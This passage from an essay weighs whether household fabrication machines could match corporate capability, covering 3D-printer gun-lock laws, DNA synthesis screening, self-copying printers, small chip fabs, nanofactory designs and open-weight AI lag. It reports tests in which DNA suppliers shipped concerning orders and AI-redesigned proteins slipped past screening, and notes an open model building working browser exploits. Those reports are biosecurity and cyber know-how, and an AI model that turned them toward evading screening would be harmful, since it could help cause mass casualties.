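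California has made its requirement even more conditional. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. If a standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has two years to publish requirements, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, so the requirement may never take effect.

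Earlier drafts of the bill were much closer to Freitas's prediction. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), they exempted printers sold only to certain industries, including aerospace and car companies, while consumers would have had to buy locked ones. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) records another proposal, to make it a crime to disable the lock in order to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions. The final version exempts printers used only for film and television props, though the department may add other exceptions.

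LegiList's *HB 1144* (2026) lists a Colorado exemption for federally licensed gun manufacturers, so a licensed company and a hobbyist with identical printers have different legal rights. Few people would call this a serious loss of equality for guns, but it would matter more if legislators extended the same arrangement to medicines or machine tools.

Legislators have found design files harder to restrict. Craig Daily Press' *To avoid governor’s veto, Colorado Democrats drop key provision from bill* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors dropped a ban on selling or distributing them because the governor would have vetoed it. New York kept its ban but reduced the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, it also added an exception for people who reasonably believe that the recipient won't print the parts illegally. Washington went further. NRA-ILA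 (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that the state's law stops private individuals from even possessing some files. California already allows lawsuits against people who distribute gun files, and the California Department of Justice (2025) describes a law that also lets the state prosecute those who help others make guns unlawfully.

The newest effort to restrict 3D-printed guns targets the printing material. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) reports that San Diego County has sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers. The county alleges that the company marketed filament for building illegal guns. Freitas expected controls on what goes into a nanofactory, and this lawsuit is an early attempt at a similar control for 3D printers.

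Nobody yet knows whether any of this reduces gun crime, because the printer locks are not in force and the laws in Washington and Colorado are only a few months old. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), the number of privately made guns that US police recovered and reported to federal authorities rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to almost 27,500 in 2023. The count doesn't show how many came from printers, and Californian officials say guns built from mail-order kits are far more common than printed ones. The new rules also apply to sales, and people around the world already own more than three million printers without the locks.

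The technology may not work well either. In Make:'s *Now lawmakers will have to develop their own solution*, the 3D-printing journalist Kerry Stevenson describes two ways to install it. Each printer could check designs itself, but it would need a powerful computer and a library of the gun designs that the state wants to suppress. Or owners could send every design to an online service that checks it. This resembles the monitored use that Freitas predicted, and it would cover people printing toys as well as people printing guns.

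A legislature might set a high standard for locks. Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321*, which failed, would have required them to reject gun designs very reliably and resist a user with significant technical skill. Stopping a careless teenager is much easier and might still prevent some deaths.

### DNA made from a data file

A DNA synthesiser builds molecules to a sequence given in a data file, and in that narrow respect it is the closest existing machine to a nanofactory. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, but some own benchtop synthesisers. Many suppliers compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity.

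In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework that would have made federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also covered companies that make benchtop synthesisers. It did not apply to buyers using private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024.

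Tests of DNA order screening have given mixed results. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers sent 38 suppliers orders that should have raised concern, and 36 shipped the DNA. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. So screening can improve quickly, but these tests didn't measure how many attacks it has prevented.

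A supplier that screens orders can also delay an order, call the customer or compare the order with earlier ones. The software in a household machine would have to approve or refuse each job on its own, and the owner could study it for years to find a way around it.

### Who controls a machine after its sale

Manufacturers sometimes add locks that no law requires. In January 2025 Bambu Lab, a popular maker of desktop 3D printers, announced software that would check for authorisation before another company's program could start a print or change certain settings. The company said this would protect printers from remote attacks. Many owners used independent programs and feared losing control of machines they had already bought.

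Within days, hobbyists had found a secret key meant to protect the new system, and Bambu Lab had promised a "developer mode" that would let users keep controlling their printers locally, without official support. By deciding which programs may run a printer, a company takes a step towards the control that Freitas's subscription model would need, although this software didn't restrict what people could make.

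EFF worries that governments will strengthen this kind of control by accident. In an earlier article on New York's proposal, it argued that established manufacturers could influence the standards, shut out competitors and tie customers to their own products. A small company or volunteer project might struggle to pay for an approved gun detector even if nobody had ever used its printers to make a gun.

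Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* describes a different approach from Phillip Torrone, an advocate of open-source hardware, whose designs anyone may study and change. He proposes exempting open-source printer software, dropping compulsory scanning and focusing on people who intend to make guns. "We prosecute people who make illegal things, not people who own tools," he writes. This approach suits products that harm a few people at a time, because police can still act after the first crime.

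*From Ukraine's War Effort to U.S. Restrictions* adds a security argument for unrestricted machines. Several hundred volunteers in more than 20 countries have printed equipment for Ukraine, including periscopes and drone parts, and they can revise a design overnight when soldiers ask for changes. A lock on their printers that blocked anything resembling military equipment might have stopped them. They still needed electronics, good materials and a delivery network, so their success is better evidence of what organised individuals can do together than of what one person can do alone.

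Right-to-repair rules already protect some of an owner's control. US copyright law generally forbids people to bypass digital locks, but since 2015 an exemption has let 3D-printer owners do so to use another company's materials. A 2024 Oregon law limits manufacturers' use of software to reject replacement parts. Rules like these would help a household keep its nanofactory running and buy cheaper feedstock. They would do little to make households as capable as corporations, because a right to repair a machine doesn't include a right to make whatever one likes with it.

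Critics of locks can also point to a long record of failure. Film companies introduced encryption for DVDs in 1996, and programmers broke it in 1999. By 2009 Apple had stopped putting copy protection on the music it sold. In 2014 Keurig released a coffee machine that didn't work with other companies' pods. After poor sales and many complaints, it brought back a reusable pod the next year.

However, locks don't always need to stop experts. Many colour copiers are built not to copy banknotes, which makes casual forgery harder even if a skilled criminal can find another way. Banknotes are easy to recognise because central banks can print a pattern on them for copiers to detect. Gun parts have no such pattern, and many look like ordinary brackets or tubes. A lock can also fail more often and still be useful if each failure does little harm, so a lock against film piracy could fail thousands of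 times, while a single failure that let someone make an engineered disease might destroy a city.

### When equal capability is the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this concern in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

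Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example. They need materials that happen to be very hard to produce, so only governments have built them. He asks what would have happened if ordinary people could have made equally powerful bombs from common materials. Governments could have banned them, but somebody would probably have used one anyway.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people have a very wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

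Suppose eight billion people each have a machine that can make a weapon of this kind. If one person in a million would use it, that is 8,000 people. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding each year, the world should expect eight successful attacks a year. If only 10,000 companies had the machines, and the same odds applied to each company, the world should expect one every 100,000 years. The true odds could be very different, and a malicious employee might misuse a company's machine. But employees usually need help from colleagues, who may notice and report them.

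The argument is that equal capability is itself the problem, because it gives the least trustworthy person on Earth the same destructive options as a well-run organisation. This reasoning applies even if most people are harmless and sellers aren't greedy. The threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and patents are irrelevant to them. That leaves prevention, through locks, control of dangerous materials, monitoring, or limits on the AI that designs products. Some developers already place such limits on their strongest models.

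Bostrom considers how far prevention might have to go, and imagines a world in which everyone wears a device that lets the authorities watch them. He recognises that a government could use such a system to establish a tyranny. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. An answer like Buterin's is that defensive technology can spread too, so that communities can survive attacks that nobody prevented.

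The hypothesis gives a strong reason to stop household machines from making a few products, but no reason to block most others. A printed gun is dangerous but can't devastate a civilisation, and an unlicensed pump isn't dangerous. If every copy of the machine came with a lock that blocked only means of mass harm, households could still provide for themselves and make nearly everything that corporations sell. They would lose far more if whoever controlled the lock could block more products whenever a manufacturer complained.

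Safety would also require limits on companies. A nanofactory that can make a plague is dangerous in a corporate laboratory too, especially if thousands of employees or AI agents can send it instructions. But governments would probably license some laboratories to make dangerous things for medicine and defence. Large companies could afford the guards, inspections and insurance that such a licence would require, but hardly any households could.

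## What a small machine can make, and whether it can copy itself

Locking a household machine matters only if it can make something that needs restricting. Freitas wanted to lock machines that could copy themselves, but no existing machine comes close to copying itself without help.

Closure is the share of a machine's parts, materials and assembly work that the machine can supply itself. A machine with complete closure would need only raw materials and energy to copy itself. Groups of machines achieve much higher closure than single ones, since a well-equipped machine shop can make most of what it contains. In *RepRap* (2011), Jones, Haufe and colleagues go further and describe all of human engineering as one system that copies itself with people's help. The difficulty is fitting enough of that system into a machine that a household could own.

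### How much of itself a RepRap printer makes

In May 2008, at the University of Bath, Bowyer's team used one RepRap printer to make all but one of the plastic parts for another. The new printer made the last part, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes. The new printer worked as well as the one that made it. Owners can adjust each new printer with screws, so errors need not build up from one generation to the next.

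How much of itself the printer makes depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Share the printer makes |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| Number of parts, counting everything | 13% |
| Weight | at most about 20% |
| Assembly work | none |

Jones and colleagues give the first two figures, which differ so much because nuts, bolts and washers make up 73 per cent of the parts. The figure by weight is a rough calculation for the second version of the printer, which weighs 7 kg and contains 1,110 millilitres of printed plastic, or about 1.4 kg if the plastic is solid. The RepRap website gives another figure, 70 per cent.

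Builders had to buy the motors, electronics, power supply, steel rods, drive belts and bearings, and the metal and heat-resistant parts around the nozzle. All the materials for one machine cost about €350. Some owners swapped the bearings for a simpler kind, which raised closure from 48 to 57 per cent. A designer can often raise closure by accepting a worse machine. For example, glue could have replaced the nuts and bolts, but the machine would have been harder to repair.

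At its usual speed, the printer takes about 58 hours to make the plastic parts for one copy of itself. Even with a supply of motors and someone to assemble the parts, it could not have matched the daily copying in Bowyer's comb example.

The number of machines still grew quickly, from four at the start of 2008 to an estimated 4,500 two and a half years later. Nobody knows how many of these were made by other RepRaps, because companies were also selling similar printers that couldn't make many of their own parts. According to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), hardly any owners printed another printer, and mass-produced printers cost much less than home-made ones.

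The printer's dependence on people was deliberate. Jones and colleagues compared it to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and rewards them with nectar. The printer works accurately and without rest, people are good with their hands, and they get useful goods in return. Almost every living thing depends on other species, so the team saw little reason, at least on Earth, to build a machine that could reproduce without help. Relying on people was a sensible way to spread a useful printer, but it left owners dependent on the companies that make motors and chips.

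### Why the last few parts are the hardest

Designers start with the parts that are easy to make. The remaining parts usually need different materials or much finer work. For example, a printer that only prints plastic can't make an electric motor, because a motor needs copper wire, steel and magnets.

Szabo's warning about adding new tools could come true because a new tool helps only if it supplies more kinds of missing part than it introduces. Suppose a machine has 100 kinds of part and can make 90 of them. Its owner adds a tool that makes motors, one of the ten missing kinds. The tool itself adds 20 kinds of part, and the machine can make 15 of those. The machine now makes its own motors but lacks 14 kinds of part instead of ten, and its closure has fallen from 90 to 88 per cent.

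Even a tiny gap in what a machine can make for itself can matter. If each copy needs one $5 chip from outside, a million copies need just $5 million worth of chips, but the machines can multiply only as fast as somebody supplies them. This is a minor nuisance if a hundred companies sell a suitable chip, but if only one does, that company controls how many machines can be made.

### What fab labs can make

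A fab lab avoids some of the limits of a single machine by putting several in one room. A typical lab has a laser cutter, 3D printers, a large router for wood, a small precision mill and an electronics bench, and the equipment costs very roughly $100,000. There are more than 2,000 fab labs, in over 100 countries. People use them to make furniture, moulds, casings and circuit boards, but normally buy the chips, motors, bearings and metal.

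Gershenfeld's longer-term goal is for one lab to make the machines for the next. Some labs have already built their own routers, mills and printers from shared designs but, like RepRap owners, they mostly bought the motors and control electronics. The labs still need a whole room, and 2035, his date for a single pocket-sized machine, is nine years away.

His centre at MIT has also tried building things from a small set of standard blocks, like Lego. In 2022 researchers there described small robots that carry and connect these blocks and could, in principle, assemble them into more robots. That would automate the assembly work that RepRap leaves to people. But some of the blocks contain motors and electronics, which the robots can't make.

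Such a system has nearly complete closure if the blocks count as raw materials and very little if they don't. Jones and colleagues had noticed the same problem with circuit boards and suggested asking what a reasonable person would call a raw material. A block with a motor in it would probably not qualify under that test.

### Making computer chips on a small scale

Chips are a good test of whether small producers can do without expensive plants, because nearly every modern machine contains them and chip plants are among the most expensive factories. In 2025 TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. That suggests a single leading-edge plant costs well over $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*, Tesla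 and SpaceX have announced a plant in Austin, called Terafab, that could cost up to $119 billion.

Much of the expense comes from lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Finer patterns allow smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip. The most advanced lithography machine, from the Dutch company ASML, costs about $400 million.

Japan's Minimal Fab project has instead tried to make the plant small. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (2016), by its developers Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, describes a plant meant to need a thousandth of the usual investment. Its tools are about 30 cm wide and 1.4 metres tall, and work on half-inch wafers without a cleanroom. Wafers go through one at a time and spend a minute in each tool, according to *Minimal Fab* by AIST, the Japanese research institute that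 developed the system. AIST claims that this cuts costs to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual level.

The chips are old-fashioned, though. Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal fab technology* gives the smallest feature as 0.8 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), which conventional plants achieved 30 years earlier. In *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), JAXA, Japan's space agency, reported a working chip with about 1,000 transistors. A phone's main processor has around 20 billion. One of JAXA's circuit engineers operated the equipment, which is fully automatic and requires no special skills.

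SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) put the starting price of a Minimal Fab at $5.8 million. A large TSMC plant then cost up to $10 billion and could process more than 100,000 12-inch wafers a month, each with 576 times the area of the Minimal Fab's half-inch wafers. A Minimal Fab that finished a wafer every minute, nonstop, would process about 43,000 a month. The TSMC plant therefore cost about 1,700 times as much and handled about 1,300 times as much silicon, so the capital cost per square centimetre was fairly similar.

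For the same investment, however, TSMC's plant could make thousands of times as many transistors as Minimal Fabs could. Intel's first Pentium, which also had 0.8-micron features, packed about 10,000 transistors into a square millimetre, while by 2020 TSMC could fit in more than 100 million. The real gap would be wider, because a wafer has to go back through the same tools for each layer of the chip. A Minimal Fab makes a small batch affordable for someone who couldn't pay for a full-sized plant, but it can't compete on price for a million chips.

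### Chips from a student laboratory

The Hacker Fab project, which began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, is much cheaper. Its members publish designs for chip-making tools that anyone can build. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart et al., 2025) describes a lithography machine whose parts cost $3,000. It prints patterns as fine as two microns, and the students have used it to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with five-micron gates. The cheapest commercial machine in the paper's comparison costs at least $100,000.

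The machine takes eight seconds to expose about 0.6 square millimetres. Covering its largest sample, a square centimetre, would take about 166 exposures, or 22 minutes for a single layer, plus the time to move and align the sample. That is fast enough for a student's experiment but far too slow for a phone manufacturer.

A lithography machine is also only one part of a chip plant. Hacker Fab's early talk *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2023) put the project's laboratory at $70,000 and 600 square feet. Even so, teams at two other universities have built the lithography machine from the published designs, a kind of copying that doesn't require a machine that can copy itself.

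Its closure is poor, however, because it cannot make two of its own parts. One is the projector chip, which forms the light pattern with tiny movable mirrors, and the other is the microcontroller that moves the sample. Gonzalez and colleagues say the projector kit has often been out of stock, so a chip shortage can delay building the machine.

Sam Zeloof, whose early work led to the Hacker Fab machine, built his first chips in his parents' garage while still at school. *Second IC :)* describes a later chip with 100 transistors and says he made 12 copies of it on one piece of silicon. Intel's first processor, from 1971, had about 2,200 transistors. Zeloof has since made features of about 0.3 micron, and in 2022 he and the chip designer Jim Keller founded a company, Atomic Semi, to develop the idea.

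The company now calls itself Fab2. Tom's Hardware reports that it designs and builds all its own tools, including pumps and valves. It aims to mass-produce small chip plants that can turn a design into a prototype within hours. It raised a reported $15 million in 2023, at a valuation of about $100 million. The article doesn't give a price for a plant or a feature size for the company's own chips.

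Fab2 draws patterns with an electron beam, which can be very precise but is slow. One patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than ASML's most advanced kind of machine needs for a whole 12-inch wafer. The method suits prototypes, but it again leaves high-volume production to the large plants.

An individual can get a chip made without owning a chip plant. Tiny Tapeout, for example, puts many people's small designs on a shared chip and pays a commercial plant to produce it. Chips are light and easy to post. A family that made its own furniture and appliances but ordered chips by mail would come close to self-provision, as long as somebody was willing to sell to it. It would still be nowhere near making everything TSMC makes, and TSMC's plants cost far too much for one person to build.

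### One nanofactory design, step by step

A nanofactory would replace all these specialised tools with one general method of placing molecules. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how it might work, building on earlier designs by Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle.

The design begins with a very large assumption. Somebody has already built a fabricator, a programmable device about 200 nanometres across that can make things as complicated as itself from dissolved molecules. (A human hair is about 400 times as wide.) At a million atoms a second, a single fabricator would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Phoenix works out how to make about 10^17 of them build something together:

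1. Each fabricator builds one block about its own size, mostly from carbon arranged as in diamond. A solid block contains 1.4 billion atoms and takes about three hours.
2. Tiny cranes join eight blocks into a larger one, twice as wide.
3. Larger cranes join eight of the larger blocks, and so on. After 19 rounds, the product is a cube 10.5 cm across that weighs about 4 kg.
4. A finished product can unfold like a tent, so it can be larger than the machine that made it.

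A crane joins two blocks just by bringing them together. Their faces have interlocking ridges that split and spread as they meet. A thin piece of diamond then drops into each gap and locks the ridge in place. The attraction between very close surfaces supplies most of the force needed. The joint has roughly half to two thirds the strength of solid diamond, depending on the size of the ridges. Two bare diamond faces might instead bond into a seamless piece, but nobody had shown this experimentally, so Phoenix didn't rely on it.

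Natural radiation would also break many of the tiny parts. He estimates that a cube of unprotected machinery five microns wide would have a 98 per cent chance of failing within a year. The factory therefore has 4,930 spare fabricators for every 8,192 in use.

The whole machine fills about half a cubic metre, weighs a little under 10 kg and makes 4 kg of product every three hours. Allowing for awkward shapes and radiation damage, Phoenix estimates that it could make another nanofactory in three or four of these cycles, or 9 to 12 hours, though elsewhere in the paper he gives 15 hours. Both estimates are close to the ten hours implied by Freitas's household machine.

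But Phoenix calls the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible". He based it on a fabricator design by Merkle and assumed that a better control system would make that design ten times as fast. Without that speedup, each block would take about 39 hours and a copy of the factory five to seven days. That is still fast, but a week's head start would be worth far less.

How much of itself the nanofactory can make depends on what counts as part of it. The blogger selenite0 thinks the basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting equipment, and doubts that it could copy itself as fast as Phoenix says. The nanofactory needs purified feedstock, electricity and chilled coolant. It might be able to make the equipment that supplies them, but that would take more designs and time.

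### Power and cooling

Phoenix allows 10^-17 joules for each atom, mostly to cover friction, chemistry and computing. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so making one would take 5 × 10^8 joules, or about 140 kilowatt-hours. Making 4 kg in three hours would require nearly 200 kilowatts.

An average American home uses a little over one kilowatt. Its electrical connection can usually supply about 48 kilowatts, so the household could run the machine at a quarter of its full speed at best. Electricity at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $24 to the cost of each kilogram of goods.

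That is a serious problem for Freitas's estimate of $1 a kilogram, which has no separate allowance for electricity. At Phoenix's energy use, home-made shoes would still be much cheaper than bought ones, but the 15 kg electric bicycle from earlier would take about $360 of electricity to make, nearly as much as its $400 factory production cost. Phoenix meant his design to be primitive, and a better one might use far less energy. Still, cheap home production seems to require an energy-efficient nanofactory.

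Clemmensen's self-sufficient household would also have a smaller surplus. If an acre of solar panels averages 50 kilowatts and has to power both the nanofactory and the production of acetylene, the household can make about 2.8 tonnes of goods a year instead of 23. That is still more than the 1.6 tonnes of non-durable goods that Freitas's family of four uses.

Nearly all of the 200 kilowatts would turn into heat. The design removes this heat with a fluid containing tiny capsules of ice, which flows through the machine at just under two litres a second. Equipment outside the machine then has to refreeze the capsules. At full speed, the machine would need about as much cooling as twenty homes with central air conditioning.

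### Whether a fabricator is possible

The nanofactory can't work unless the fabricator does, and scientists have disagreed for decades about whether the fabricator can work. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all. There wouldn't be room for these fingers, because they would be made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

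Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs had no such fingers. A device would hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. They pointed out that ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already build large molecules in a programmed order without a finger for every atom.

Smalley answered in a published exchange in 2003 that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that machines like them could hardly make steel or silicon chips. If Drexler's machines worked differently, Smalley wanted to know what chemistry they would use, because he didn't think pushing two molecules together would be enough to make them react as intended. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or liquid solvent, and that machinery would move the molecules.

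Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. But Smalley asked a good question about chemistry. The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions, but it doesn't show that a dry, stiff one can make diamond. To answer Smalley fully, someone would have to demonstrate enough reliable reactions to build a fabricator.

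The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, points out that very small objects shake constantly from heat, bend easily and stick to one another. Cells make use of these effects, relying on the shaking to fold their proteins and the stickiness to fit them together. Drexler's stiff gears and bearings would have to overcome the same effects. Jones also doubts that tiny diamond parts would keep their planned shapes, that friction would be as low as Drexler expects, and that a nanofactory could take in feedstock without letting in stray molecules that would jam it.

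Drexler had calculated the effect of shaking in his 1992 book *Nanosystems* and concluded that sufficiently stiff parts could still place molecules with very few errors. He argues that cells are soft because of what evolution had to work with, so their softness doesn't show that stiff machines would fail. That is a fair reply to the claim that engineers must copy biology, but his case is weaker on the questions about surfaces, friction and stray molecules, because a calculation may leave out an effect that would stop a real machine.

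### What laboratories can do now

Mechanosynthesis means forming chemical bonds by positioning molecules mechanically. In 2003 a Japanese team removed a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using only the pressure of a microscope tip. Such work has long been difficult because researchers usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In 2025 CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, described a way around this problem. Its researchers covered a surface with specially designed molecules, then used them to image the tip and to pull chosen hydrogen atoms off the tip.

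This is progress towards Drexler's kind of chemistry because it gives researchers control of both sides of the reaction. However, removing hydrogen is only one of the steps needed to build something, and the microscope is vastly larger and more complicated than anything it makes. Even if it could place one atom a minute without stopping, it would take about 2,700 years to make one of Phoenix's blocks. Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration to work towards a complete machine, but its website now describes that goal in the past tense.

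DNA can position much larger pieces at once. Researchers design strands that stick to one another in a planned pattern and fold into a chosen shape. In 2025 Oleg Gang's group at Columbia University reported methods for designing DNA frames that assemble themselves into complex three-dimensional structures, some on the surface of a chip. An earlier team made small DNA devices that copy themselves by folding and joining other pieces of DNA.

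Like MIT's block robots, these devices don't fully copy themselves, because they only assemble parts supplied to them. Chemists or suppliers make the DNA strands. The resulting structures work in liquid and are much softer than diamond. They could serve as scaffolding that holds other molecules in place, but they can't yet make the parts for a general-purpose factory.

AI has helped most with proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his group reported AI-designed enzymes that catalyze a multi-step reaction. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could start with designed proteins and use those to build better machines. That first step, designing the proteins, now looks much more practical.

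Living cells, or ribosomes and other machinery taken from them, still have to build a designed protein from DNA instructions. Cells are the only small machines that come close to making all their own parts. A household could grow cells that make useful chemicals or materials, but nobody knows how to develop this into a machine that makes phones.

### What a takeoff would change

A takeoff would probably speed up this work, but it's hard to say by how much. Forethought's estimates of doubling times start once the machines exist, and Phoenix's calculation starts after the fabricator has been invented. Phoenix calculates that one fabricator could grow into a full-sized nanofactory in about 40 days if every design worked the first time. He doesn't estimate how much time debugging and redesign would add, but thinks the design is simple enough that they might be fairly quick.

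How long it takes to build the first fabricator depends a lot on how much of the work is experimental. Suppose it would take 30 years at today's pace, with 20 spent on design and calculation and ten on experiments. If AI made the design work almost instant, the experiments would still take ten years. Robots that ran ten times as many experiments at once could cut that to one year, but only if the experiments didn't have to wait for one another's results. If Richard Jones is right about friction or unstable surfaces, faster research might mainly show sooner that this kind of nanofactory can't work. AI would then have to find a different design, perhaps one much closer to a living cell.

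## Whether individuals would have the designs and the AI

Any fabricator needs a design for what it makes, and a household that wants to match a company's power can't rely only on designs other people have already invented.

How much a household's AI could invent depends on how good the model is and how much computing the household can pay for. With a small monthly subscription, a person can ask a very good model how to improve a pump, but few people can afford to have thousands of copies of the model work on it for a year.

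### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and the developer can't take it back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best of these models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

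The four-month figure comes from a generous test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for particular skills, and they are longer:

| Models compared with the leading closed models | Lag | Date of estimate |
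|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, all skills | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Best open-weight model, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

The furniture test probably comes closest to measuring what the owner of a home fabricator would need. It uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds to test visual and spatial reasoning. Scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a seven-month lag on this skill is large.

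Models that fit on a gaming card lag further because the best open-weight models are too big for one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has 32. A household could rent time on a hosting company's computers instead, but it would then depend on that company much as Freitas's family depends on whoever controls the gas pipe.

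The card cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made its estimate. The AI Bench, a buying guide, now puts a new one at $3,800 or more. That is still less than Freitas's nanofactory, so the family that buys the nanofactory could probably also afford to run an AI that does the engineering, though the AI would be up to a year out of date.

The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It also warns that hosting companies may run open-weight models badly in private tests, which would make the gap look too large.

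Benchmarks also leave out a lot of what an engineer does. Most consist of problems with checkable answers, but designing a pump also involves finding out what its users want, noticing that a seal has worn oddly, and remembering what broke last year. A company's AI can search years of test records that no household has, so the same model would be more useful to a company than to a household.

Still, open-weight models can now do valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They dismiss DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, because nobody used it for valuable work.

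A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability between models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60. In a takeoff, the same lag would leave a bigger gap. If closed models improved twice as fast and open-weight ones stayed six months behind, the gap would roughly double.

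An AI that is a year out of date is good enough to design a kettle for a family, because kettles don't change much in a year. It is much less useful to someone who wants to sell a better kettle before a company does. Most of these estimates of the lag also reach or exceed the six months that Kokotajlo thought was probably too long for defence against a hostile AI.

### Models and features that most people can't get

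Epoch also thinks the lag is longer because its index leaves out models without enough public test results, and companies don't always release their best models. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI limited some strong models or features to selected customers.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations, mainly so they could find and fix security flaws, and did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest time METR could measure.

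OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra similarly. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required staff to use the model only in more secure research environments, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations and later to ordinary paying customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

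OpenAI's staff may have had Astra before that. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rose from around $160 a day in July to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that employees got access to the model in late July. If so, they had it more than a month before any customer, and measuring the lag from release dates would leave out that time.

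These limits don't stop anyone from designing a pump. They would matter more if developers extended them to chemistry or biology, because a household designing new materials or medicines would then have a less capable AI than a licensed laboratory. The limits also seem more like a delay than a permanent barrier. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

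Some limits are due to cost. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw, a popular free program for running AI agents. An agent can make thousands of requests a day, and Anthropic decided that a flat fee could not cover the computing. OpenAI did let OpenClaw's users connect their subscriptions, for $23 a month.

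### What a laboratory's supply of AI would cost one person

In August 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any given moment on its main internal platform, according to company figures from September reported in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

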